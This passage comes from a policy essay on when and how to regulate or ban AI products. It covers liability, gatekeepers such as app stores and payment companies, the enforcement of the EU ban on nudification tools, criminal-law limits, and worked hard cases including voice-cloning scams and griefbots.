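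Companies may also escape being sued because victims don't know who hurt them, each victim lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer, or the injury appeared only after the evidence was gone. This again favours regulation.

The last factor is administrative cost, which usually favours liability. Courts get involved mainly when something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful companies too.

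Liability worked well in the case of Air Canada's chatbot. In 2022 the chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after he had flown. The airline's rules did not allow this, and it refused to pay. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

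Liability works much less well for software that sorts job applications and unfairly marks some groups down. The table compares the two cases.

| Factor | Air Canada's chatbot | A biased hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk | The airline can compare the chatbot's answers with its own rules | The developer and employer could test for bias but may prefer not to look |
| Ability to pay | The airline can easily pay | A small developer may be unable to compensate thousands of applicants |
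| Chance of escaping suit | Low, because the customer had a screenshot and knew what he had lost | High, because applicants seldom learn why they failed |
| Administrative cost | Low, in a tribunal for small claims | High, because both sides need experts and access to confidential records |

Applicants can still sue over hiring software. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday for discrimination after employers using its software had rejected him more than 100 times, and in 2025 a federal judge let him invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join part of the case. But an applicant rejected once by one employer has no reason to suspect the software.

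Herbosch explains in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that AI makes such cases harder because developers do not write out the steps a machine learning system follows, so even they may be unable to predict or explain a particular result. Herbosch favours adding narrow duties to existing law to keep documentation and make clear who is accountable. Those duties would help here because an applicant could use an employer's test records to show that the tool was biased, and an employer that had to keep such records would find it harder to avoid checking for bias.

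Pfeiffer (2023), in *First, Do No Harm*, relies more heavily on liability. He expects an agency that approved AI products one by one to be too slow, and would instead let government agencies and groups of victims sue over harms too widely spread for individuals to pursue. Developers who followed the best practices of the time would face smaller penalties. With more parties able to sue, companies are less likely to escape a lawsuit, but the proposal does nothing about companies that cannot pay. Reducing penalties for following best practice is also risky in a young industry, because companies may largely decide what counts as best practice.

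### App stores, payment companies and insurers

A gatekeeper can act without a statute, a proven injury or a victim willing to sue. The harder it is to do business without the gatekeeper, the more power it has.

After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Apple removed the social media app Parler from its store, saying that Parler did too little about posts that encouraged violence. Apple let the app return that May, after Parler agreed to moderate posts more strictly. The change mostly affected Apple's own devices. The iPhone version hid posts that Parler's software labelled as hateful, but people could still find them on other versions.

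Payment companies can change a whole service because they control its income. In December 2020 the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof wrote that the pornography site Pornhub carried videos of rape and child abuse. The bad publicity led Pornhub to announce within days that only verified users could upload videos. After Mastercard and Visa stopped processing payments on the site, Pornhub also took down all videos from unverified users, which were most of its collection.

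Insurers can demand precautions in return for cover. *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (Rappaport, 2017) describes how insurers have pressed American police departments to rewrite their policies and retrain officers. The threat to withdraw cover is credible because a town without insurance may be unable to afford a single large lawsuit. Maywood, California, closed its police department in 2010 after losing its insurance.

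Pfeiffer hopes that insurers will do the same for AI by requiring developers to meet safety standards, but insurers may prefer to avoid the risk altogether. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An insurer has no reason to inspect a risk it doesn't cover, though a developer without cover may become more careful.

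### Rules without a legislature

The objection to gatekeepers is that nobody elected them. A legislature has to debate a ban in public, and a person accused of breaking it gets a hearing and can appeal. A payment company can force a lawful business to close by refusing to process its payments, without a public debate, a hearing or an appeal.

In July 2025 the Australian campaign group Collective Shout urged payment companies to stop serving online shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. The game shop itch.io responded by hiding all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including many unrelated to the complaint. Valve, which runs the larger shop Steam, also removed games. Mastercard denied requiring any restrictions on lawful games, but Valve said that payment processors had cited one of Mastercard's rules. A developer whose game was hidden or removed could not tell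 which company had made the decision, and could not contest it.

When both major card networks refuse an online business, it has almost nowhere else to go, so the refusal works much like a ban. Gatekeepers can reply that they are only choosing whom to do business with, and Mill gave people the same freedom to avoid a man whose conduct they dislike. A bookshop that refuses to stock a novel does the author no wrong, but that author can go to another bookshop.

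The Pornhub and itch.io cases also differ in whether the material could wrong real people. Many of the people in Pornhub's unverified videos may never have agreed to appear there, and the site had no reliable way to find out. The itch.io games showed fictional characters. Private companies have a strong reason to refuse material that wrongs identifiable people, especially when courts act slowly. But when the complaint is only that lawful fiction is disgusting, a company with so much power should leave the decision to its customers.

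Legislators can also require gatekeepers to behave more fairly. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms, including app stores, must give reasons when they remove something and, unless they are small, provide a way to complain. The Act does not cover card companies, but extending it to them would be sensible.

Officials may try to use gatekeepers to get around the limits on their own power. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its political views. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the group's freedom of speech. An official who wants app stores or card companies to refuse a lawful AI product should therefore ask the legislature for a ban, which the product's developer can challenge in court.

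## Whether a ban can be enforced, and what it costs

A ban on an AI product is difficult to enforce if the product is a website with an anonymous owner abroad, or a file that anyone can copy. Critics of a proposed ban therefore often say that it could never work, even if they accept that the harm is real.

### The argument from unenforceability

The argument runs as follows:

1. Many people will evade the ban.
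2. A ban that many people evade prevents little harm.
3. Trying to enforce it takes money and police time that would do more good elsewhere.
4. A law that people break openly teaches them contempt for law in general.

A legislature should therefore not pass the ban.

The number of people who evade a ban depends largely on how easy it is to supply the product in secret. A casino needs a building and staff, so the police can find it, but one person can run a nudification site from a country that does not enforce European law.

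Even a ban that many people evade may prevent a good deal of harm, because users differ in how much trouble they will take. A 14-year-old who finds a nudification tool in an app store may try it on a classmate that afternoon, but he might well lose interest if he had to find a foreign website and pay in cryptocurrency. A man obsessed with his former girlfriend will take the trouble. A ban that stopped only casual users could still prevent serious harm, because a bored boy who passes a picture round his school can hurt a girl as badly as a stalker can.

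The cost of enforcing a ban depends on whom the authorities pursue. Prosecuting every user would take thousands of investigations, but making app stores and payment companies stop serving a supplier would take only a few letters.

The British poll tax gives some support to the claim about contempt, since people evaded local taxes more for years afterward. But many people thought that tax unfair, whereas few would defend using AI to undress a stranger in a photograph. People don't respect the law against burglary any less because the police catch few burglars. They may lose respect for a government that announces a ban and then doesn't try to enforce it, and such a ban will also do little to mark the conduct as wrong. The argument is therefore strongest against a ban that many people resent and that officials cannot practically enforce against suppliers.

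### The first days of the EU ban

The EU ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, with Benjamin Shultz, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudification websites were still open in Germany and Italy that morning. Green members of the European Parliament commissioned the research, which the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation also published (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. Even if all visits from the EU stopped, the sites would keep about five-sixths of their traffic.

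To avoid undressing a real person, the researchers gave each site a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman. No site rejected the picture for its content. Eight began to undress the woman without payment, and six produced a free nude image.

This does not prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the woman in the picture did not exist. But the sites' main safeguard seemed to be a box or pop-up in which users confirmed that they had consent, which is hardly adequate because anyone can click it. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest that regulators either get full access to how the sites process uploads or set up legally protected tests with real photographs that people have donated. Donated photographs seem the better choice, since access to real uploads could expose victims' pictures to more people.

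The one site that had gone offline was governed by Estonian law. Two of the ten sites were registered in the EU or connected to it, and people outside the EU ran the other eight, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. A single site is too little evidence that European operators give up first, though that would make sense.

Some governments were not ready either. Bot Mutiny reports that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had not yet appointed an authority to enforce the ban. Austria's deadline had passed on 2 August 2025, according to a press release from Grüne (2026), the Austrian Green party. The press release also describes a letter in which 81 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to enforce the ban actively instead of waiting for complaints. Germany was better prepared. Its regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, received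 more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act, according to Köver (2026) in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. Victims can also go to court themselves without waiting for a regulator, according to the European Commission.

Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member whom deepfake makers have targeted, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". Her impatience is understandable, but a regulator must identify a site's owner and hear the owner's side before imposing a fine, and that takes far longer than a few days. So far, the evidence shows only that the threat of fines did not make most large operators leave by the first morning.

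A fairer test would be whether visits from the EU fall over the next year relative to visits from elsewhere. Use was probably growing before the ban. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* put visits to ten leading sites at just over 10 million in October 2025. The list of sites may have changed since then, but if the rise to 38 million is even roughly right, a ban that only held European traffic steady would still have had some effect.

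### Where authorities can apply pressure

An operator abroad can ignore a European fine, but it relies on companies that cannot. Customers find it through app stores, search engines and advertisements, and other companies handle its logins and payments and keep its website running.

An app store that looks only for apps with obvious names will miss most of those that can undress people in photographs. In November 2025 the Dutch foundation Offlimits, which works against online abuse, found no apps made specifically to create nudes in Apple's and Google's stores, and concluded that the stores had apparently managed to ban them. Two months later, Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) counted 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could easily make sexualised images of women. The findings are compatible, because an app that swaps faces or animates photographs can undress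 someone without advertising it.

For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the same Tech Transparency Project investigators then set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls, and tried the first 15 apps that each store returned for each of 14 search terms. Both stores blocked the most explicit terms, but harmless-sounding ones led to apps that could undress people or put them into sexual videos. In all, the accounts had access to 135 such apps. Parental controls made little difference because the stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps. The 135 apps had been downloaded 5.5 billion times in total, but that includes downloads by people who wanted an ordinary photo editor, so it does not show how many people used the apps to make nudes.

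The stores respond to pressure. *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reports that Apple removed several apps in July 2026 after legal action. Apple also tightened its rules three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. But apps that the stores had deleted still worked on the test phones. Apple also complained that developers add the forbidden feature after a reviewer has approved the app. A store would have to retest apps after approval to catch them.

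Search engines have the same difficulty with synonyms. *A year on* (Lai, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the British charity Internet Matters tried three phrases on Google, Bing and Yahoo. One phrase returned only articles about the problem, but for another, eight of Google's first ten results were nudification sites. The charity found 21 such sites on the first pages of results, and none checked visitors' ages. Since the search engines could evidently keep these sites out of the results for one phrase, they could probably do the same for the others.

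Advertising brings in people who were not looking for a tool. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudification tools on Meta's services in 2025. Marsh notes that Meta blocked some search terms and sued one advertiser, but Mantzarlis and Shultz still found advertisements on Meta's services for the platform behind one of the ten sites when the EU ban began. Meta is paid for these advertisements and can review them before they run, so it has less excuse for carrying them than a search engine has for listing the tools among billions of pages.

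Payments may be the most effective place to intervene, because the sites exist to make money. Indicator reviewed 85 nudification websites in 2025 and estimated that together they averaged 18.5 million visitors a month and had income of up to $36 million a year, WIRED reported that July. Shared equally, that would be about $420,000 a site, although a few sites probably earn most of it. A fine of 7% of that amount would be under $30,000, but a site that lost card payments could lose most of its customers. The sites in the Offlimits check typically gave away a few pictures and then charged for more. Several paid users 25% to 50% of what their invited friends spent, so a site that cannot take payments also loses this way of recruiting customers.

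Payment companies have not cut the sites off completely. At least five of the ten leading sites accepted Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut in December 2026, according to Grüne (2026). Some of the 85 sites took card payments through intermediaries, which can hide from a card company what its customer is buying. Sites could also switch entirely to cryptocurrency, which would keep their determined customers but make paying much harder for a schoolboy with a bank card.

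Technical services are just as concentrated. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of the 85 sites, and 53 let users log in with Google accounts, according to beSpacific's *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. In December 2026, all ten leading sites used Cloudflare and eight offered the Google login, Grüne reports. A site can replace a login button in a day and, with more effort, move to a less scrupulous host.

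Shultz and colleagues want to legally require app stores, payment companies, web hosts and the registrars that sell web addresses to check whom they serve. They also want search engines to remove every result for a website once authorities have seized its address. Such duties are better than voluntary promises, since most of these companies already forbid this conduct in their own rules. A law could also entitle developers to reasons and an appeal, which they lack when a card company acts alone.

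Legislators should not assume that one more rule will be enough. Offlimits argued in 2025 that the sites were already breaking data protection law by processing sexual images without the consent of the people shown, and that Dutch criminal law offered several ways to prosecute them. The EU ban makes it clearer that the sites are illegal, but authorities still have to enforce it.

### The gap left by open-weight models

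Closing a website does not remove the model behind it. According to Mantzarlis, at least two of the ten leading sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen. Qwen is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so an operator who loses one website can download the files again and start another.

People can also make these images without the websites. Hugging Face, the best-known library of open-weight models, hosts small user-made tools called Spaces that other people can run in a browser. In 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics prompted the nine most popular image-editing Spaces, in plain words, to undress a woman. Seven did so, according to The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps*. Hugging Face's rules already forbade sexual images without consent, but only 3% of the Spaces in the audit moderated their own output.

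AI Forensics then put up its own Space, which recorded people's requests but made no pictures. It received more than a thousand requests in a week. Nearly three-quarters were sexual, and 83% of those, or about six in ten of all requests, asked the tool to undress the person in a photograph. Almost 7% of the sexual requests concerned a child. These figures come from one tool in one week, and people whom ChatGPT or Gemini has refused may be especially likely to try such a tool. Still, people made these requests even though AI Forensics had never advertised the tool for sexual use.

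France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and the police reporting service Pharos (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

Defenders of open-source software object that a library of models is not a nudification service, and that the same reasoning would make every cloud company responsible for what its customers do. This is a good objection to holding Hugging Face liable for every file it stores, but a much weaker one for popular tools that run through its own service. A small nonprofit tested nine of them, so Hugging Face could test them regularly and suspend those that fail.

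Nobody can moderate a model that a person runs at home, and copies will survive even if a host takes down the original files. Authorities could find private use only by searching people's computers, an extreme measure. A ban on tools therefore can't prevent all private use, and the criminal law on making and sharing sexual deepfakes has to deal with the users who are discovered. This gap matters less while running a model at home takes some skill and a good computer, but both requirements are likely to ease.

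### Two gambling bans

Gambling regulators have dealt for longer with products that people can buy from anywhere. In 2018 Belgium's Gaming Commission decided that paid loot boxes counted as gambling under existing law. A company that sold them without a licence risked a fine of up to €800,000, and the people responsible risked up to five years in prison.

Four years later, the legal researcher Leon Xiao checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium for random rewards that players could buy. He found them in 82 games, as he reported in *Breaking Ban* (2023). An earlier survey of the British top 100, which he also worked on, found them in 77, although Britain had no such ban.

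A list of top-grossing games may understate what the ban achieved, because a game withdrawn from Belgium drops off the list and another game with loot boxes may take its place. To comply with the ban, Electronic Arts stopped selling the currency that Belgian players used to buy random packs in its football games, and Nintendo withdrew two mobile games from the country. But a Belgian child who opened a popular game in 2022 was still very likely to find loot boxes in it.

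Xiao concluded that the regulator had not effectively enforced Belgium's ban on loot boxes and lacked the resources to do so. New games appear constantly, many from foreign companies that may never have heard of the ban. He also warned that an unenforced ban may give parents a false sense of security. Parents who believe that Belgium has got rid of loot boxes have less reason to check what their children are buying.

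In August 2025 India's parliament banned online games played for money, including games of skill such as poker and fantasy cricket. The law punishes companies that offer or advertise the games, and banks and payment firms that handle the money, but not players. The leading Indian companies suspended their money games within days. They had offices, staff and bank accounts in the country, so they could not wait to see whether anyone would enforce the law.

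Opponents warned that players would move to offshore betting sites, which pay no Indian tax and don't have to answer complaints. Those sites were already a large business before the ban, and the government issued 1,524 orders to block gambling websites and apps between 2022 and June 2025. The shift is therefore hard to measure, because a count of visits to offshore sites after the ban would include people who already used them. A good estimate would follow the same players' payments before and after August 2025, much as American economists did when they studied legal sports betting. India's ban closed the domestic market, but without such an estimate we can't tell whether it reduced how much people lose.

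Belgium's ban left a popular feature on sale because the regulator had too many sellers to check. India's ban quickly removed the large domestic sellers but could not remove the foreign ones. Nudification tools have many small suppliers, mostly abroad, so a ban on them faces both problems. This makes the companies those suppliers depend on especially important for enforcement.

### What a working ban costs

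An enforced ban can also remove lawful material, especially if legislators draft it loosely. Minnesota's law on nudification tools takes its list of intimate parts from the state's sex crime code, which includes the buttocks and inner thigh, and it applies whether or not the person pictured objected. Mike Masnick (2026) of the blog Techdirt argues that the law therefore covers many images that may do no harm. A cautious company might refuse to edit a woman's picture of herself in a swimsuit. The EU's consent rule avoids much of this problem but creates another, because a service that wants to prove consent has to identify its users and the people pictured.

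Uneven enforcement rewards companies that don't comply. In Belgium, companies that obeyed the regulator gave up income that their noncompliant competitors kept. If EU authorities close only the sites with European owners, customers will move to the foreign sites. Enforcement that depends on officials' taste can also fall on unpopular groups, as it did on the gay and lesbian bookshop in Vancouver.

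Users who switch suppliers after a ban may end up with a worse one. A gambler who moves to an illegal site may lose the right to bar himself from playing or to recover his deposit. Nudification tools harm the person in the picture rather than the user. A few of the sites that Offlimits tested refused photographs of children, but most did not. If regulators closed only those few, some users would move to sites that accept such photographs. Authorities should therefore begin with the worst sites, even if the others are easier to act against.

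### Comparing benefits and costs

A ban passes a simple test if the harm it prevents exceeds all the costs it creates and no milder measure would do better. The table uses invented numbers for a country where people make 10,000 sexual deepfakes a year with nudification tools, each doing an average of $2,000 of harm. A ban on the tools prevents 6,000 of these deepfakes. Of the 4,000 that remain, 1,000 come from worse sites than before, which adds $1,000 of harm each.

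| Effect of the ban in one year | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes prevented | 6,000 × $2,000 | +$12 million |
| Extra harm from worse sites | 1,000 × $1,000 | −$1 million |
| Lawful images blocked by mistake | 200,000 × $5 | −$1 million |
| Privacy lost to identity checks | 100,000 × $10 | −$1 million |
| Investigations and punishment | | −$2 million |
| Total | | +$7 million |

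The costs come to $5 million. At $2,000 of harm per deepfake, the ban would be worthwhile if it prevented more than 2,500 of the 10,000 deepfakes, even if people evaded it almost three times out of four. Someone who thinks $2,000 is too little for what a victim goes through could use $10,000, and the ban would then need to prevent more than 500.

Vague wording could easily reverse the result. If it led companies to block 2 million lawful images instead of 200,000, the costs would rise to $14 million and exceed the benefit. Vague wording is therefore a better reason to reject a particular ban than the likelihood that some people will evade it.

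Legislators must also compare the ban with milder measures. Suppose that requiring app stores and payment companies to drop nudification tools would prevent 5,000 deepfakes, a benefit of $10 million, at a total cost of $2 million. The net benefit would be $8 million, compared with $7 million for the ban. Legislators should start with that requirement and add the ban only if the benefit of preventing more deepfakes would justify the additional cost.

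A ban on betting or companion apps also takes them away from people who use them happily. Their loss can be so large that the ban would not be worthwhile even if it were perfectly enforced, and better enforcement would increase the loss.

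## The criteria applied to hard cases

A law can prevent more harm than it causes and still be unjust. Jailing a few innocent people as an example might deter others from making sexual deepfakes, but it would badly wrong those jailed. Theorists of criminal law have therefore proposed limits that do not depend only on adding up harms.

### Husak's limits on criminal law

The American philosopher Douglas Husak thinks the United States has far too many criminal laws. Ordinary people cannot know them all, so officials can choose whom to prosecute, and they often choose members of unpopular minorities. In *Overcriminalization*, a review of Husak's 2008 book, Gardner explains that Husak proposes seven limits on new crimes.

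A law must aim to prevent a nontrivial harm or evil, the conduct it forbids must be wrongful, and offenders must deserve their punishment. Its supporters must also justify it. Husak takes three more limits from intermediate scrutiny, the test the Supreme Court applied to Texas's age checks. The state must have a substantial interest, the law must directly advance that interest, and it must be no broader than necessary.

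Gardner doubts that the requirements of harm, wrongfulness and desert would restrain many legislators, because nearly everyone who proposes a new criminal offence believes the conduct is harmful or evil. Some conduct is also wrong only because a sensible law forbids it. For example, leaving the digital marker off a harmless AI image wrongs nobody until a justified law requires markers, so legislators cannot use its wrongfulness to decide whether to pass that law. Gardner thinks it is much harder to show that a law prevents enough harm to justify its burden.

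Wrongfulness still matters, because a conviction tells the public that someone has done wrong. But the requirement that punished conduct be wrongful may have exceptions. The encyclopedia article *Theories of Criminal Law* discusses a man who keeps a gun safely on his wall because he likes how it looks. If a ban on guns would save many lives, and he could easily have given his up, it may be fair to punish him even though his gun endangers nobody. The same reasoning would cover a collector who keeps a tool for generating child abuse images and never runs it.

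### Criminal law as a last resort

Many theorists also hold that the state should use criminal law only as a last resort, because punishment is usually its most severe response to lawbreaking. Langer (2024) adds that punishment is unevenly distributed in the United States, where Black people make up 14.4% of the population but 32% of state and federal prisoners.

Jareborg, in *Criminalization as Last Resort (Ultima Ratio)*, gives a rough order for trying other measures before criminalization. The state should start by presuming that it need not interfere. If it must interfere, it should prefer help, insurance and licensing to coercion, private lawsuits to official penalties, and official penalties to criminal punishment. For betting, that might mean first paying for gamblers' treatment, then setting licence conditions, then allowing claims for refunds, then fining companies, and only then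 prosecuting their directors.

The main objection is that some wrongs deserve public condemnation even if milder means would prevent them equally well. Husak, in *Applying Ultima Ratio*, uses the example of rape. If self-defence courses prevented as many rapes as the criminal law does, nobody would repeal the law, because punishment also expresses how gravely the rapist has wronged someone. Courses and punishment together would also probably prevent more rapes than either alone.

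Jareborg largely accepts this. He thinks the blame offenders deserve is reason enough to criminalize the worst wrongs, such as murder and torture. For lesser wrongs, he concludes that the last-resort principle adds nothing to an ordinary weighing of reasons, since legislators can rarely test every milder measure first. Tadros, in *Crime and the Distribution of Security*, similarly calls the principle a platitude if it means only that no better alternative exists. Tuori (2013), in *Ultima Ratio as a Constitutional Principle*, defends the traditional version against Jareborg.

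But the appeal to condemnation can justify too much. Husak points out that supporters of drug laws defend them as a moral message, while critics deny that drug users deserve censure. Gardner would let the state send such messages only if doing so prevents a proportionate amount of harm. He adds that if not punishing something meant condoning it, the state could never tolerate anything. The objection to last resort is therefore convincing for sexual deepfakes, which gravely wrong an identifiable person, but not for a chatbot's flattery, where a milder rule is preferable if it works equally well.

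Most bans on AI products carry fines for companies but no prison terms, so the last-resort principle can also guide the choice between kinds of ban. Tadros notes that civil proceedings have a lower standard of proof and often do not require proof of intent, so they cannot fairly condemn a person the way a criminal court can. A legislature might fine companies that supply a forbidden tool and reserve criminal charges for people who knew what it was for. But Jareborg reports that administrative fees in Sweden are often heavier than criminal fines, even though the people who pay them have weaker protections. Duff gives a similar warning in *A Criminal Law for Citizens* about replacing crimes with equally burdensome regulations.

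### Curl and Rozenshtein's framework

According to *Mapping AI Policy*, by Justin Curl and Alan Rozenshtein, American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and almost 150 of them became law. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that legislators cannot design such laws well until they know which harm they want to prevent. They sort harms into six groups: misinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm.

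They then list seven factors that affect a law's design. Legislators should consider whether to prevent a harm or respond to it afterwards, whether to restrain attackers or protect their targets, and whether the law would concentrate power in a few companies. They should also consider how precisely the law can target harmful uses, whether officials can enforce it, who could prevent the harm most cheaply, and whether regulation is the right tool at all.

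Finally, legislators must choose whom to regulate. They could regulate chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, model developers, companies that build applications, platforms that help people use or spread the results, or the users themselves. Chip makers are few, so rules for them are easy to enforce, but those rules cannot separate good uses from bad ones. Restricting chips to stop voice fraud, for example, would also restrict medical research. A company that sells voice copying could instead check that the speaker has agreed to it, and a bank could hold a suspicious payment for a day.

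The framework is most useful for choosing a target, which debates about the harm principle often neglect. But it has no test for whether anyone has been wronged or has consented. A man who enjoys six hours a day with a companion app and a man who cannot stop using one both fall under psychological harm, although a ban would protect only one of them. Curl and Rozenshtein say they do not advocate particular policies, so this is a limit of their project rather than a mistake. Legislators still have to answer these moral questions before they choose a target.

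### Six questions in order

The arguments about harm, consent, norms and enforcement lead to six questions:

1. Does the conduct wrong an identifiable person?
2. How grave is the harm, and can anyone reverse it?
3. Did the people affected consent, and were they able to?
4. Is the private gain too large, or the actor too hidden, for norms to work?
5. Can legislators draw the ban narrowly, and can officials enforce it?
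6. Would a milder rule do as well?

A ban is unjustified if the conduct wrongs nobody and creates no serious risk of harm or grave public offence. It may still be justified when there is no identifiable victim, because a polluter or the developer of a dangerous model may harm people whom nobody can name in advance. Free and informed consent from everyone affected also normally rules out a ban. Arneson's seat belt example may be an exception, since the law prevents a terrible injury and requires almost no sacrifice.

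The gravity of the harm is the criterion that comes closest to justifying a ban by itself. If conduct does grave and lasting harm to someone who did not consent, the state should forbid it even if norms already deter most people, provided that it can write a workable rule. The failure of norms strengthens the case for a ban but is not enough alone, since norms also fail to stop people from boasting, which should not be illegal.

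Vague wording is enough reason to reject a particular draft of a ban, but legislators can rewrite the draft. Evasion weakens the case for a ban but doesn't defeat it, unless officials could enforce the ban against almost nobody. If a milder rule would do as well in every respect, including expressing any condemnation the wrong deserves, that is enough reason to reject a ban.

*Theories of Criminal Law* reports that some theorists distrust any fixed test and prefer to weigh everything about each proposed law. A fixed test can still protect people from legislators' mistakes, such as failing to see the value in lives unlike their own. A legislator who has never been lonely, for example, may see nothing worth protecting in a companion app. Asking about consent before enforcement makes it harder to overlook the people who are happy using the app.

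The table gives short answers for five cases.

| Question | Scam call in a cloned voice | Chatbot imitating a dead parent | Undisclosed AI love letter | Satire in a politician's voice | Betting offers timed to losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person wronged | Listener and person imitated | Perhaps the parent | Recipient | Usually nobody | Bettor |
| Gravity | High, often lasting | Uncertain, user can stop | Slight | Usually slight | High for some |
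| Consent | None | Parent's often unknown, user's may be weak | None to the deception | Criticism does not need it | Weak while chasing losses |
| Norms work? | No | On relatives, less on sellers | Often | Mostly | No |
| Narrow, enforceable ban? | Narrow but hard to enforce | For a few practices | No | For lies about voting | Yes |
| Milder rule enough? | No | For most uses | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
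| Result | Ban | Limited ban | Social norm | No ban | Ban the feature |

People with different principles will sometimes disagree about these results. A legal moralist looks for immoral conduct, a follower of Mill looks for harm to others, and a welfare economist adds up a rule's effects on everyone's wellbeing.

### A scam call in a cloned voice

Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports a fraud that wrongs two people. The mother is terrified and may lose her savings, and the scammers use the daughter's voice against her own family. If the mother pays, she has not meaningfully consented, because she is paying to free a daughter who has not been kidnapped. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, describes a case in which the person imitated was a public official.

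Social norms cannot restrain callers who hide their identity and can make a lot of money. Federal prosecutors have charged three men over a $129 million scheme that used AI to impersonate executives, according to WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* (2026). A ban on impersonating people to obtain money is narrow, and fraud law already covers most of what it would prohibit.

Milder measures work best alongside the criminal ban and do not replace it. Arshad's expert recommends that families agree on a safe word, and *AI Scams Threaten Seniors* (2026) reports that banks use AI to detect suspicious payments. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, so a government should fund call tracing before it lengthens sentences.

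The moralist, the Millian and the economist would all support this ban, but for different reasons. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1967 that theft itself only moves money from one person to another, and that society loses the effort thieves put into stealing and everyone else puts into locks. If a bank refunded the mother in full, an economist would have less reason to care about her case. A moralist would still want the caller condemned, and a Millian would still count the mother's terror and the risk to the next victim.

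### A chatbot imitating a dead parent

Suppose a woman gives her late father's messages and recordings to a company, which uses them to make a chatbot that talks like him. Her father may be the person wronged. Feinberg thought some interests survive death, such as the interest in a good reputation. If the father wrote that he didn't want to be imitated, the company overrides his decision about something very personal. If he left no instructions, it is much harder to say that anyone has wronged him.

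The daughter has chosen to use the chatbot, but grief may make that choice less voluntary. This is more likely if the company sends her messages in her father's voice when she tries to cancel. Otherwise she can stop whenever she likes, and nobody has shown that talking to such a chatbot generally makes grief worse. Her brother may find it unbearable to hear, but he can avoid it unless she plays it at family dinners, which relatives can settle between themselves.

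Legislators could require companies to respect a recorded refusal and forbid them to use the dead person's voice to keep customers paying. Both rules are narrow, and a company's own records would show whether it obeyed. A complete ban would deprive people of a comfort they have freely chosen. Curl and Rozenshtein mention a Tennessee bill that would make it a felony to train a language model to comfort people in open-ended conversations. Such a law could stop the daughter's chatbot, but also one that a therapist had tested and supervised.

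A moralist might condemn any imitation of the dead as disrespectful. Devlin would probably hesitate, since twelve random jurors might well disagree about it. A Millian would leave the daughter alone and regulate the company. A welfare economist would weigh the comfort users get against any dependence, and would count the father's wishes mainly because living people care about what happens after they die.

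### An undisclosed AI-written love letter

A man asks a chatbot to write a love letter, signs it and gives it to his girlfriend. He wrongs her if he lets her believe he wrote it himself. But she has probably lost little she could name, and he can apologise and write another letter. She did not consent to the deception, which gives her a complaint against him but does not make the harm grave.

A man who has an AI write his love letter saves half an hour, but if the woman he sends it to knows him well, she may notice that it doesn't sound like him. Guilt and the risk of disappointing her will often be enough to deter him. If they aren't, a ban would hardly help, because the police would have to read private love letters to enforce it.

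Some moralists would agree that this is none of the state's business. Duff (2019), in *Criminal Law, Civil Order and Public Wrongs*, argues that the state has reason to criminalise only public wrongs, meaning wrongs that properly concern people as fellow citizens. A borrowed love letter concerns the couple, just as cheating at golf concerns other golfers. The philosopher Michael Moore thinks every moral wrong gives the state some reason to punish, but he could still accept that privacy and expense outweigh that reason here.

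A Millian would let the girlfriend complain or leave, but would object if she published the letter to humiliate her boyfriend. An economist might approve of the letter if it made her happy and she never found out. That is a good reason not to judge personal relationships only by how pleased people are. If the man were a stranger sending the same letter to 500 women and asking each for money, he would be committing fraud, and the answers would be the same as for the scam call.

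### Satire in a politician's cloned voice

A comedian posts a song in which a copy of a minister's voice boasts about breaking every election promise. The minister is easy to identify and has not consented, but nobody needs a politician's permission to mock them. The song wrongs the minister only if listeners take it for a real recording and it does unjust damage. The minister may then be able to sue for defamation.

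If listeners understand the comedian's joke, the harm is slight. The harm is graver if someone posts a ten-second excerpt without explanation the night before a vote, because nobody can run the election again. But in that case the person who posted the clip, rather than the comedian, has deceived voters. Criticism can affect the comedian because she performs under a known name and depends on an audience, but it may not affect someone who posts anonymously.

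A broad ban would probably cover both. *Mapping AI Policy* reports that in January 2026 a federal court in Hawaii blocked that state's law on election deepfakes, as another had done in California, because it could discourage parody and satire. A narrow ban on false recordings about when or how to vote would not cover the song. For other clips, a note in the caption and a quick correction are milder and usually enough.

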